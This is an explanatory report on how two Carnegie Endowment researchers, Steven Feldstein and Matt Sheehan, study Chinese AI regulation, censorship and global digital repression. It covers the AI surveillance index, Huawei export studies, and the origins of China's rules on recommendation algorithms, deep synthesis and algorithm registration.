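# Carnegie Endowment analysts on Chinese AI regulation, censorship and digital repression

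## The question of AI and Party censorship, and the researchers who study it

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China, uses censorship and guidance of the media to decide what people in the country can read, say and see promoted. This power is called information control. Analysts disagree about whether generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request, will loosen or tighten the CCP's hold on information. The most familiar kind of generative AI is the chatbot, which answers typed questions using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more.

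Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, have written widely used studies relevant to AI and Party censorship. Steven Feldstein studies how governments across the world use digital technology against their own people, and Matt Sheehan studies how China makes its AI rules.

The argument for loosening starts from the fact that a chatbot composes a new answer to every question, so nobody can check all of its answers in advance, as an editor can check a newspaper article. Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that chatbots particularly trouble Beijing because their answers could lead people to question Party rule. Lists of blocked words are much better at stopping forbidden names than unwelcome judgements in ordinary words. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI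 chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) describes how ChatYuan, an early Chinese chatbot with a long list of blocked words, responded to questions in February 2023. When a tester asked for a comment on Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, it returned only a notice about "rule-breaking terms". But it also described China's macroeconomic environment as "not optimistic", against the official guideline that media should promote "positive energy".

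Those who expect tighter control argue that AI makes censorship, surveillance and propaganda cheaper, including for companies that could afford little of them before. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that the technology companies Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship platforms and sell them to smaller firms. These systems scan large volumes of material, flag likely violations and delete banned items within seconds. More than 100 job postings for content censors showed that companies still want people for the cultural and political judgement that the software lacks. Job postings and company filings are good evidence of what firms sell and whom they hire, but poor evidence of how much forbidden material gets through.

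The two arguments can both be right, since chatbots may be hard to censor and still help the authorities censor others. Some facts fit either argument. In one three-month period the authorities took down nearly 1 million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Without a count of what the censors missed, we can't tell whether they caught most of this content or only a small part of it. Chatbots can also repeat the official line. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three Chinese chatbots that, when asked to compare Chinese-style democracy with Western systems, used the CCP's phrase "whole-process people's democracy" and rated it the better model. But developers lose control of a Chinese model once a user downloads it and runs it locally. The China Media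 Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, points out that the regular updates to lists of blocked keywords only reach models with an internet connection. Carnegie's own writers still treat the matter as open, and Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, considers both the strengths and the limitations of the new tools.

### Information control before chatbots

The older system worked through people whom the authorities could name and punish. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) explains that the CCP has largely been able to choose which stories the media feature since it took power in 1949. State and Party outlets carry the chosen message and also send signals to regulators and companies. When the *People's Daily*, the CCP's flagship newspaper, attacks a product or business practice, lower-level regulators may take up the problem and companies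 may back away from it. In 2016 Xi demanded that official media take "the party" as their surname. Non-state outlets face restrictions on what they can publish about many public events and government actions. Information control therefore involves deciding what people see first as well as deleting content.

Private websites became part of the censorship system in September 2000, when the State Council, China's cabinet, legally required them to censor themselves. The rules are available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). Commercial sites need a licence, and non-commercial ones must file with the authorities. Article 13 requires every provider to guarantee that its content is lawful. Article 15 lists nine kinds of forbidden content, including material that subverts state authority, harms "national honour and interests", spreads rumours or is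 obscene. The last category covers anything else that laws or regulations prohibit. A provider that discovers such material must stop its spread at once, keep the records and report it to the state. If it fails, the regulator orders it to correct the fault, and in grave cases cancels its permit or closes the site.

The same rules require news and publishing sites to keep a record of what they published, and access providers to record users' accounts and the times they were online. Both must hold the data for 60 days in case the authorities ask for it. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), from Freedom House's annual survey of internet freedom, notes that Chinese authorities have also required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012. Companies do most of the monitoring for the state at their own expense, and categories as loose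 as "disordering social order" give cautious managers reason to delete more than the law requires.

The companies are overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and drafted most of China's AI rules. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to the State Internet Information Office, which the government set up in May 2011 to clean up the internet, manage online news and coordinate online government propaganda. In 2014 the leadership reorganised that office, gave it authority over online content across the country and changed its English name to the CAC. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese internet policy at Leiden University, sees the change as part of a wider centralisation between 2012 and 2014, in which Xi's new administration put digital technology at the centre of propaganda and social control and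 closed channels for public deliberation.

The CAC is both a Party body and a government body, an arrangement officially called "one institution with two nameplates". It issues regulations and fines companies under its government name, and under its Party name it is the office of a CCP cyberspace commission that Xi chairs. Since 2018 the official list of institutions has placed it directly under the CCP's Central Committee. When DigiChina wrote, its director was also a deputy director of the Central Propaganda Department. Creemers told Kuo (2023) in *In a League of Its Own* that this Party identity gives the CAC more political weight than an ordinary ministry has. The CAC also oversees a fund that takes "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in major digital businesses.

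The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is hard to study. According to DigiChina, it does not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual disclosure report that government agencies are legally expected to produce. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022, it withheld the full decision, citing national security. Researchers have to infer its reasons for a particular rule from drafts, speeches, newspaper articles and conversations with people who took part.

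The CCP's censorship system relied on a person choosing what to publish. Sheehan argues that even after private media and websites appeared, the CCP could always hold someone responsible for featuring a story. Recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user of an app sees, replaced that person, and in 2017 the CCP began trying to control these algorithms.

China's regulators then wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms (2021), deep synthesis (2022) and generative AI (2023). "Deep synthesis" is a Chinese regulatory term for text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered, including deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a real person's face or voice. It means nearly the same thing as "generative AI". All three sets of rules use the algorithm registry, a CAC database in which companies must file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion.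 The public can see a shortened version of each filing. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC's authority, turns the general rules into specific tests for companies. Writers on China often use "party-state" to mean the CCP and the Chinese government together, and the two are hard to separate in a regulator like the CAC.

### Feldstein and Sheehan

Feldstein came to the subject from American foreign policy, having worked as counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, director of policy at the US Agency for International Development, and, under President Obama, a deputy assistant secretary of state for democracy, human rights and labor. In 2019 he published the AI Global Surveillance Index, a country-by-country record of AI surveillance technology in use. In May 2020 he was an associate professor at Boise State University and a nonresident fellow at Carnegie, according to USCC's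 *Steven Feldstein* (2020), a biographical note from a commission that advises the US Congress on China. He now directs Carnegie's Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program. His staff page, Carnegie Endowment's *Steve Feldstein*, also lists a global inventory of commercial spyware and a book on technology and war, *Bytes and Bullets*, published in September 2026.

Feldstein's main work on political control is *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), which draws on field research in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia and won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order. The book defines digital repression as a state's use of digital technology to watch, coerce or manipulate people so as to "deter specific activities or beliefs that challenge the state". In an interview with E-International Relations, Feldstein divided it into five groups of techniques: surveillance, censorship,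 social manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and the persecution of particular people for what they do online. Information control overlaps with digital repression, but it leaves out much of surveillance and includes the everyday steering of the news, which may target no one in particular.

Sheehan, a senior fellow in Carnegie's Asia Program, lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, for part of that time as the first China correspondent of the World Post. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute. Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* records that he reads, writes and speaks Mandarin, which matters because his evidence is mostly Chinese documents. His first book, *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), is about ties between China and California.

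Sheehan made his name on AI rules with two papers. *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) surveyed the rules and proposed the "policy funnel", a model of the stages a Chinese AI rule passes through. The 2024 paper applied the model to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Since then Sheehan has often worked with Scott Singer, a Carnegie fellow who specialises in advanced AI governance, and the two direct the project described in Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, they argued that control and economic growth have pulled Chinese AI policy in different directions since 2017. Sheehan's list of selected work includes later pieces on China's plan to spread AI through its economy and on draft rules for AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners.

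Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy. This notice appears under Sheehan's 2023 paper and on the page for Feldstein's book, so the views in both works are their authors' own and can't be cited as Carnegie's position on Chinese censorship.

### What kinds of evidence they offer

Between them the two researchers use four kinds of evidence, with different blind spots.

| Kind of evidence | Main example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
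|---|---|---|---|
| A count across countries | Feldstein's AIGS Index, 2019 | Which governments have AI surveillance technology and where it came from | How heavily a government uses it, or whether it works |
| Field case studies | Feldstein's book, 2021 | Why governments in three countries chose the methods they did | How typical those countries are, or how events run inside China |
| Tracing rules through documents and interviews | Sheehan's papers of 2023 and 2024 | Which worry set off a rule and who changed it along the way | Whether companies obey it, or what users end up seeing |
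| The record of later policy | Singer and Sheehan's work from 2025 on | When Beijing tightens or relaxes its rules | What effect the change has on readers |

Feldstein's main works are global in scope. China appears in them chiefly as a supplier of surveillance and censorship tools to other governments, and as a model of how far repression can go, above all in Xinjiang, where the authorities have combined mass surveillance, censorship, DNA collection and AI. Sheehan's main works are about rules inside China. His 2023 paper covers only national documents that explicitly and primarily aim to regulate AI or algorithms, which excludes local regulations, the data protection law and policies for promoting the AI industry.

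Neither researcher set out to measure whether censorship succeeds, which would require finding out how much forbidden material gets through, who reads it and what they make of it. Sheehan's 2024 paper comes close to the subject when it describes a technical committee that began work for the CAC in 2019 on three topics: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security", which largely meant using AI to detect illegal content. Sheehan follows the first two into law but leaves out the third, because that work aimed to build detection tools rather than write rules. That choice is reasonable for a study of regulation, but people who expect AI to strengthen the CCP are thinking mainly of those tools.

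## Cross-country evidence: Feldstein's surveillance index and his book

### The 2019 index

In 2019 there was little public information about which governments used AI to watch people. To fill the gap, Feldstein (2019) examined 176 countries for the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, published in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. He took his list of countries, with two exceptions, from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates political systems and leaves out states with fewer than 250,000 people. One full-time researcher and some volunteers reviewed news articles, company documents, academic papers and reports by campaign groups, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They trusted major newspapers such as the *New York Times* most and leading national outlets next. They counted blogs and other web articles only if several other sources supported them.

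For each country, the team checked whether public sources showed that the government had AI surveillance, and which of three kinds. Smart city or safe city platforms link cameras and sensors across a city to a command centre, and counted only if they were directly connected to public security. Facial recognition systems compare faces on camera with a database. Smart policing software uses arrest records, locations and other data to identify suspects or predict crimes. The paper gives no minimum scale of use for a country to count as having AI surveillance. Feldstein excluded technology that only supports surveillance, such as cloud computing. He also excluded countries such as Hungary and Belarus, where he had hints of AI surveillance but could not verify them.

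At least 75 governments, or 43% of the total, were using AI surveillance. Facial recognition was the most common kind, used in 64 countries, followed by smart or safe city platforms in 56 and smart policing in 52. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and the telecommunications company Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American firms were present in 32 countries, and the Japanese company NEC in 14. Governments often bought from companies in several countries. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build safe cities while the British arms maker BAE sold mass surveillance systems and NEC sold facial recognition cameras.

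Democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to have AI surveillance. Feldstein found it in 51% of liberal democracies, 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of each of the two groups in between. He concluded that a country's political system is a poor predictor of whether it will adopt AI surveillance, and that military spending is a better one. Of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces, 40 had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126. But big military spenders also tend to have more money and technical skill, as Feldstein acknowledged, so the link doesn't show that military priorities drive the purchases. Part of the gap between democracies and autocracies may also come from openness, because an elected city council may have to publish a contract that an autocracy can keep secret.

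The entry for the Philippines shows that a "yes" in the index can mean little. The country has a tick in all six yes-or-no columns: the three kinds of surveillance, Chinese technology, US technology, and membership of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Saudi Arabia has the same six ticks. The Philippines entry also ranks the country 46th in military spending and lists Boeing, CITCC, IBM and Huawei as key companies. But in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), Feldstein wrote that people in the Philippines told him their government's Chinese systems were largely "security theater", meant to intimidate but with no real effect on public safety. Campaigners and members of parliament had also delayed funding for Huawei's "Safe Philippines" project.

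Feldstein chose not to grade countries by how much surveillance they carried out, because he had so little information that the grades would have depended heavily on the researchers' own views. He also did not try to separate lawful surveillance from abuse, so a system for catching car thieves counts the same as one for tracking dissidents.

### Errors, corrections and the 2022 update

In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, the video surveillance trade publication IPVM objected that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision was already selling AI cameras in virtually every country, far more widely than the index suggested. IPVM also found that some of the evidence concerned ordinary cameras. Two of the sources were 2009 case studies of simple cameras made by Axis. Feldstein presented his count of 75 countries as a minimum, but if some countries got a "yes" because of ordinary cameras,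 the count could be too high in some places as well as too low in others.

IPVM's other main complaint was that the index misjudged the contrast between China and Western liberal democracies, because China uses AI surveillance far more. The index didn't capture this difference because it recorded only whether a country had the technology. The "key companies" column was worse, since for China it included Axis, which has a negligible presence there, but not Megvii, a facial recognition company that did 95% of its business in the country. IPVM also thought that ranking suppliers by number of countries favoured Huawei and IBM, because they had documented their city projects better than others.

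Feldstein accepted some of this. He removed the Axis material and a Canadian source about facial recognition in a privately run shopping mall. He also relabelled sources about smart cities that had nothing to do with surveillance, and said they had never counted towards the results. He defended the broader project by saying that he cared about large-scale government use. A thousand facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre mattered more to him than a few standalone cameras bought by a police department. That distinction is sensible, but the index doesn't measure scale.

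Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the total to 97 of 179 countries.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Smart or safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not counted | 38 |

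The two editions do not show how fast the technology spread, because the second adds "big data" tools and social media surveillance. Its sources also go back to 2012, so some of the new entries may be older systems that the first search missed. Feldstein also changed how he classified political systems. In 2019 he averaged ratings from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem, according to Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, while in 2022 he used V-Dem's categories. India and the Philippines were classified as electoral democracies in the first edition and as electoral autocracies in his 2022 analysis. By V-Dem's categories, 52 of the 97 countries were democracies.

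### Do Chinese exports increase repression?

A separate count supports the view that China is a major supplier. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, searched company, government and media reports in four languages and found that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance and policing platforms since 2008. But adopting them may change very little. Feldstein reports that after Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat for several years. He also quotes Greitens's judgement that rigorous evidence on what these systems do outside China was "thin to nonexistent".

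In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Countries that buy from Huawei tend to be poorer and more populous than others and to receive more Chinese aid, so simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would be misleading. Carter and Carter instead estimated how repressive each buyer would have become without Huawei.

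Their method, called generalised synthetic control, first uses the countries without Huawei projects to find trends that many countries share. It then works out how closely each buyer followed those trends during at least five years before its purchase, and projects the buyer's path forward. The difference between the projected and actual level of repression is the estimated effect. The model is:

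Y_it = β_it·Treated_it + δX_it + λ_i f_t + ε

Y_it is the repression score of country i in year t. Treated_it is 0 before a large enough transfer and 1 from the year of the transfer onwards, so β_it is the effect of the transfer. X_it contains known influences such as income, protests and coups. λ_i f_t captures the shared trends and each country's response to them, and ε is the remaining error.

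In autocracies, Huawei transfers increased internet filtering and shutdowns, monitoring of social media, and arrests for political posts. The average autocracy scored 0.94 for filtering and the average democracy −1.28. A transfer of at least $1 million raised an autocracy's score by about 0.40, a little under a fifth of the gap between the two. Across the four measures, the effects were 10% to 25% of the difference between autocracies and democracies. In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect, although some estimates show a slight rise in filtering. Further tests suggested that active civil society groups, the rule of law and free media protect people in democracies.

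The repression scores come from experts, who might assume that a government with many Chinese projects must be repressive. Carter and Carter tested for this bias by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, and found no similar effect. Growth in internet access did not explain the result either. Communications projects make up about 90% of the money and often include network equipment that can inspect and block internet traffic. The study is therefore better evidence about telecommunications networks than about facial recognition or other AI.

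Feldstein doesn't think China is the main cause of digital repression elsewhere. In his chapter of *Digital Repression*, edited by Ogden and Hagen (2023), he reports that officials gave low cost as their most compelling reason for buying Chinese technology, and that European, Israeli and American companies sell far more spyware than Chinese ones. Carter and Carter's results fit much of this, since population, low income and earlier Chinese aid predicted Huawei transfers while autocracy did not. But Carter and Carter also cite other research showing that Chinese facial recognition exports go disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest. Imported equipment can still help a government do more, even if domestic politics determines what it wants to do.

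### The Rise of Digital Repression

Feldstein's 2021 book treats AI surveillance as one tool among many. His 2019 paper listed six kinds of digital repression, including cyber attacks and hacking. The book drops cyber attacks as a separate category and keeps the other five. Since these include censorship and disinformation, the book is more useful than the AIGS Index for thinking about information control.

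The book also scores countries by how much digital repression they carry out, using data from the Digital Society Project, which asks experts to rate how governments and parties behave online. Feldstein (2025) combines eight of these ratings in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*. They cover filtering, shutdowns of the internet and of social media, social media censorship and monitoring, arrests, and false information spread by governments and by parties. He uses factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a single underlying quantity behind several measures that rise and fall together. A second index combines four ratings of what a government is capable of doing. The latest edition covers 2005 to 2024.

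More authoritarian countries generally score higher, but there are exceptions. Colombia, an electoral democracy, had the highest score (1.09) among the 67 hybrid regimes and weak democracies that Feldstein listed in 2022. India scored 0.97 and the Czech Republic −1.10. Carter and Carter's four measures come from the same family of expert ratings as Feldstein's scores, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

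Feldstein's field research adds detail that such scores leave out. In Bangkok, he interviewed senior policymakers and intelligence officials at length. He found that the Thai government leaves most internet users alone but treats a small group of perceived enemies harshly. Officials and activists both told him "we are not China", he writes in *Steven Feldstein's "The Rise of Digital Repression"* (2021), a blog post built around a page of the book. In the Philippines, he found that President Rodrigo Duterte relied mainly on disinformation and social media manipulation. Ethiopia's government often shut down the internet. Feldstein told E-International Relations that opposition groups responded by passing on information through physical networks and eventually helped force a change of leadership.

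Feldstein attributes these differences first to politics. A government that already represses people will look for digital ways to do it, and its choice of tools depends on its administrative capacity, its technology, its security forces and what the public will tolerate. Brazil has a strong tradition of free expression, so blocking websites would provoke a backlash, and politicians there have used disinformation instead. Rulers also face what he calls the "dictator's digital dilemma", the problem of encouraging new technology without losing political control. Thailand's government avoids some kinds of repression when business leaders fear that these would drive away foreign investment.

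Anita Gohdes, a political scientist at the Hertie School, called Feldstein's book "the most detailed stocktaking of the various aspects of digital repression to date". Espen Geelmuyden Rød, of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also admired it but could not see why AI and big data had their own chapter, since governments already use them in ordinary repression. He noted that the case studies come from volatile political environments and wondered what consequences digital repression has in stable autocracies. China is a stable autocracy, so the book's three detailed cases are a weak basis for conclusions about it.

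### Can AI replace the people who carry out repression?

A ruler who depends on a large security force has to pay it and worry that it will seize power. Feldstein argued in 2019 that AI reduces both problems because software can do much of the watching. It can also watch far more people than human agents can. Citizens who don't know whether a program is reading their messages may censor themselves without anyone using violence. In a separate paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein added that AI is particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime.

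Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor make a similar case in Ogden and Hagen's collection. They argue that governments once had to recruit, train and arm thousands of loyal people to run an effective surveillance force, but can now import the technology and train a small number to use it. They also report that autocrats who rely more on digital repression face a lower risk of protest. That finding is consistent with the argument, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular, and secure rulers might have both better technology and fewer protests for other reasons.

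Several of the known cases still involve many people. Thailand's government has reportedly trained more than 100,000 students as "cyber scouts" to monitor others online, and royalist groups publish the profiles of people they accuse of insulting the monarchy. In Uganda, Carter and Carter recount, police needed Huawei engineers in their office to help them spy on the opposition leader Bobi Wine. Even in Xinjiang, where a police platform combined camera footage, checkpoint scans and bank and health records to identify suspects, security forces had to find and detain the people it flagged. AI seems to save more labour in watching people than in acting against them.

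### What this implies about censorship in China

Censorship should be easier to automate than policing, since software can delete a post by itself. In a March 2026 newsletter, *How Governments Use Tech to Erode Democracy*, Feldstein wrote that human reviewers alone can't keep up with China's more than one billion internet users. AI can help them suppress material in advance instead of deleting it afterwards. But tighter repression of speech leaves the authorities with less useful data for training their systems. The newsletter is about AI as a tool for censors, and Feldstein's indexes have no category for chatbots, so neither provides much evidence on whether chatbots are hard to censor.

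The AIGS Index leaves out censorship. The Digital Repression Index includes it, and Feldstein writes that no other authoritarian government has reached China's level of digital repression. But the experts who provide the scores rate how much a government censors, so a high score could mean that its censorship works well or that it has to censor constantly because material keeps getting through.

Carter and Carter's study gives some indirect support to the view that AI will strengthen the CCP. Digital tools increased repression where courts, media and civil society could not restrain the government, and those restraints are weak in China. The comparison is limited because their estimates cover governments that bought equipment from abroad, while China develops its own. They also cite earlier research showing that Beijing's censorship depends heavily on its power to make Chinese companies remove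 content. Most other autocracies lack that power because Western companies run their main social networks and typically refuse such demands. Feldstein comes closest to measuring this power in his capacity index, which includes a government's ability to regulate online content as one of its four ratings.

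## Evidence from tracing rules to their origins: Sheehan's papers of 2023 and 2024

Sheehan tried to find out why Beijing writes particular rules by working backwards from the finished text, a method he calls reverse engineering. He splits a rule into its terms and requirements, then traces each one to the people and events that produced it. Expert ratings provide some evidence that Beijing is good at regulating online content, but they can't be used to explain why it writes a particular rule.

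The method works best when a rule contains an unusual phrase. The Chinese term for "algorithmic recommendation" is distinctive enough that Sheehan could look for its first uses in state media. Between 2014 and 2016 it appeared about once every couple of months, in passing, in articles on business and technology. From late 2016 the articles became more frequent, and several attacked the news app Toutiao. Sheehan then looked for the same concerns in later documents, including two sets of CAC rules from 2019, a plan by the CCP's Central Committee from December 2020, and a slide deck in which an industry alliance described its work for the CAC. He also talked to advisers who had helped with the drafting.

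In his 2023 paper, Sheehan arranged the influences into the four layers of the policy funnel. Real-world events, such as a new technology or business model, are at the top. They create a problem and limit the possible answers. Xi's views and CCP ideology then shape how officials understand the problem. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over what to do. Finally, ministries and Party bodies draft the rule and bargain over it.

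Sheehan found little sign that Xi managed the AI rules personally. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for these rules, and Sheehan traced many clauses to academics or think tanks. Xi still sets the general direction, and no official will adopt a rule that contradicts his stated wishes.

Sheehan warns that rules "pinball" between the layers and that each layer's importance varies from case to case. The funnel could therefore fit almost any rule's history, which makes it more useful as a list of places to look for a rule's origins than as a theory that a new rule could prove wrong.

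### The ranking of motives

Sheehan ranked information control, and the political stability the CCP expects from it, as the overriding goal of the rules. The second goal was to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China, and the third was to create good conditions for China to lead the world in developing and using AI. He considered leadership in global AI regulation a "nice-to-have" that had little influence on the rules.

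His evidence on the last point is good. A government seeking international prestige would be unlikely to start with recommendation algorithms, which get little attention in global debates about AI. The 2021 rules don't contain the term "artificial intelligence". Chinese policy advisers had also hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, and saw having to go first as a difficulty.

The rest of the ranking depends more on which documents Sheehan chose. He left out policies for promoting the AI industry, so economic ambition was bound to look less important. He also concentrated on rules drafted by the CAC, whose main job is to control online content. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what the CAC wanted than of the Chinese government's overall priorities.

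### Toutiao and the choice of news

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Toutiao in 2012. Toutiao's software selected stories for each user based on their interests, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform. He said he did not want to teach users any values and denied that the app needed an editor-in-chief. Later that month a *People's Daily* editorial rebutted him without naming Toutiao, arguing that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary.

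In September 2017 the newspaper's website published three articles in three days complaining that algorithms spread vulgar material, trapped readers in an "information cocoon" and could harm content creators. In December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the company replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the CCP's version of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and another regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder apologised and promised to bring his algorithms into line with national values.

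Some of the complaints were fair. State television accused Toutiao of showing users dubious medical advertisements, and an employee of a different news app told Sheehan that their team added sexual content to people's feeds whenever user numbers fell. But Sheehan argues that the main dispute was over who chooses the news. Toutiao chose stories based on each reader's interests, which made it harder for the CCP to give everyone the same account of events.

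The text of the 2021 rules supports Sheehan (English version in Toner, Creemers and Webster 2022, *Translation*). Article 11 requires companies to set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and to present material that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches. Article 14 forbids companies to use algorithms to manipulate those lists or influence public opinion. Companies must therefore steer readers where the CCP wants, but may not do so for their own purposes.

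The Toutiao case is evidence that an AI system weakened the CCP's information control, and that officials recovered much of that control by pressuring the system's owner more than three years before the formal rules. The remedy suits a news feed, where staff can put an approved story at the top, but is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no front page.

### Protection for delivery workers

In 2020 about 6 million people in China delivered restaurant meals, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set deadlines and calculated pay. As the companies competed, they often tuned the algorithms to cut delivery times and pay as far as possible.

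In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publishing house, described how delivery riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet deadlines, and how some died. The article drew heavily on sociologists such as Sun Ping, who had spent years surveying riders. It went viral, and state media joined in the criticism. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm".

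The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms the next month. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du 2022) first set out the link between the riders and these rules, and Sheehan's 2024 paper adds detail. Advisers on the drafting told him that the *Renwu* article and the anger it caused had led to the clause on workers. Their accounts are stronger evidence than a resemblance between two texts, although they may prefer to remember the process as responsive to experts and the public.

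Sheehan contradicts himself about when the clause appeared. In one passage of the 2024 paper he lists it among the changes between the draft and the final version, and in another he writes that the August draft already included it. The second account is right, because the clause is Article 17 in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), an English version of the draft. The final version moved it to Article 20 and named pay, rest and vacation among the rights that companies must protect.

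The date matters because the CAC issued the draft alone. Three other government bodies signed the final version, including the market regulator, which Sheehan thinks probably asked for a clause on monopolies. The CAC had accepted the protection for workers before any of them signed.

A comparison of the two texts also brings out changes that have nothing to do with public anger over delivery work.

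| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final rules, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers scheduled by algorithm | General duty to protect their rights | Also names pay, rest and vacation |
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Banned | Ban removed |
| News | No separate article | Licence required, fake news banned, and only news from state-approved organisations allowed |
| Competition | One mention of "improper competition" | Separate article that also bars monopolistic acts |
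| Older users | No separate article | Companies must consider their needs and help prevent fraud |
| Largest fine set by the rules | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Control over news tightened, while users lost an explicit protection against discrimination. Sheehan's method tends to miss such losses because it starts from the finished rule, so it is much better at tracing ideas that succeeded than those that officials rejected.

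### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put the face of the actress Yang Mi onto another actress in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video went viral, and he removed it and apologised within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had proposed a ban on using technology to violate a person's rights over their own likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store and caused another outcry. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules that required labels on false audio and video made with deep learning, the technique behind deepfakes.

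The Central Committee's plan of December 2020 called for rules on "deepfakes", but the title of the CAC's January 2022 draft used "deep synthesis". Sheehan traced this term to a May 2020 report by the in-house think tank of Tencent, which has large film, streaming and games businesses. The think tank called "deepfake" an unscientific name that stigmatised a useful technology, and recommended "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report.

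The final rules of November 2022 require companies to label AI-generated content and check both users' requests and the results. Companies must also remind anyone who edits a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. Content that might affect national security or "the nation's image" needs a security assessment.

Tencent may have got more regulation than it wanted. Its report described many applications besides face swaps to show how useful the technology was. The CAC's definition was similarly broad, covering AI-generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan thinks the report may have encouraged this wider scope, but he acknowledges regulators may have planned it anyway. He also could not find out whether Tencent lobbied for the term or officials picked it up on their own. The case is good evidence that a company supplied the term, but only suggestive evidence that it changed what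 the rules cover.

The deepfake case also fits the ranking of motives less well than the Toutiao case. Sheehan writes that concern about online content prompted both sets of rules, but also that deepfakes first arose as a threat to people's privacy and likeness rights. Political control may have become a motive later, as the CAC took charge of the subject.

### The algorithm registry

Chinese authorities have long required people and companies to register many things, from building projects to the colour of a car. Registration normally creates a record and gives the authorities no power to refuse. Non-commercial websites had to register from the early days of the Chinese internet, and in 2019 the CAC created a similar system for blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

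Sheehan found two possible sources for applying this idea to algorithms. In 2016 a student died after receiving a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's leading search engine. The legal scholar Liu Deliang then called for a registry that would include Baidu's algorithm, because outsiders could not tell whether the company had altered search results for money. Later, an expert the CAC consulted on the 2021 rules mentioned New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. The two systems publish similar descriptions, but New York's helps citizens oversee their government, while China's covers private companies and gives the state more information than the public.

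The registry in the 2021 rules covers algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or can mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting a service, a company must file its name, the service's form, the algorithm's type and area of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app. The deep synthesis rules later extended this duty to companies that provide technical support.

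The CAC published the first filings in August 2022, with short, non-technical descriptions of how each algorithm worked. Companies must disclose much more in the private part of the form. Sheehan learned from screenshots in a user manual that they must list their training datasets and state whether their data includes biometric or identity information. Some companies had to file more than five times for a single app because it used several algorithms.

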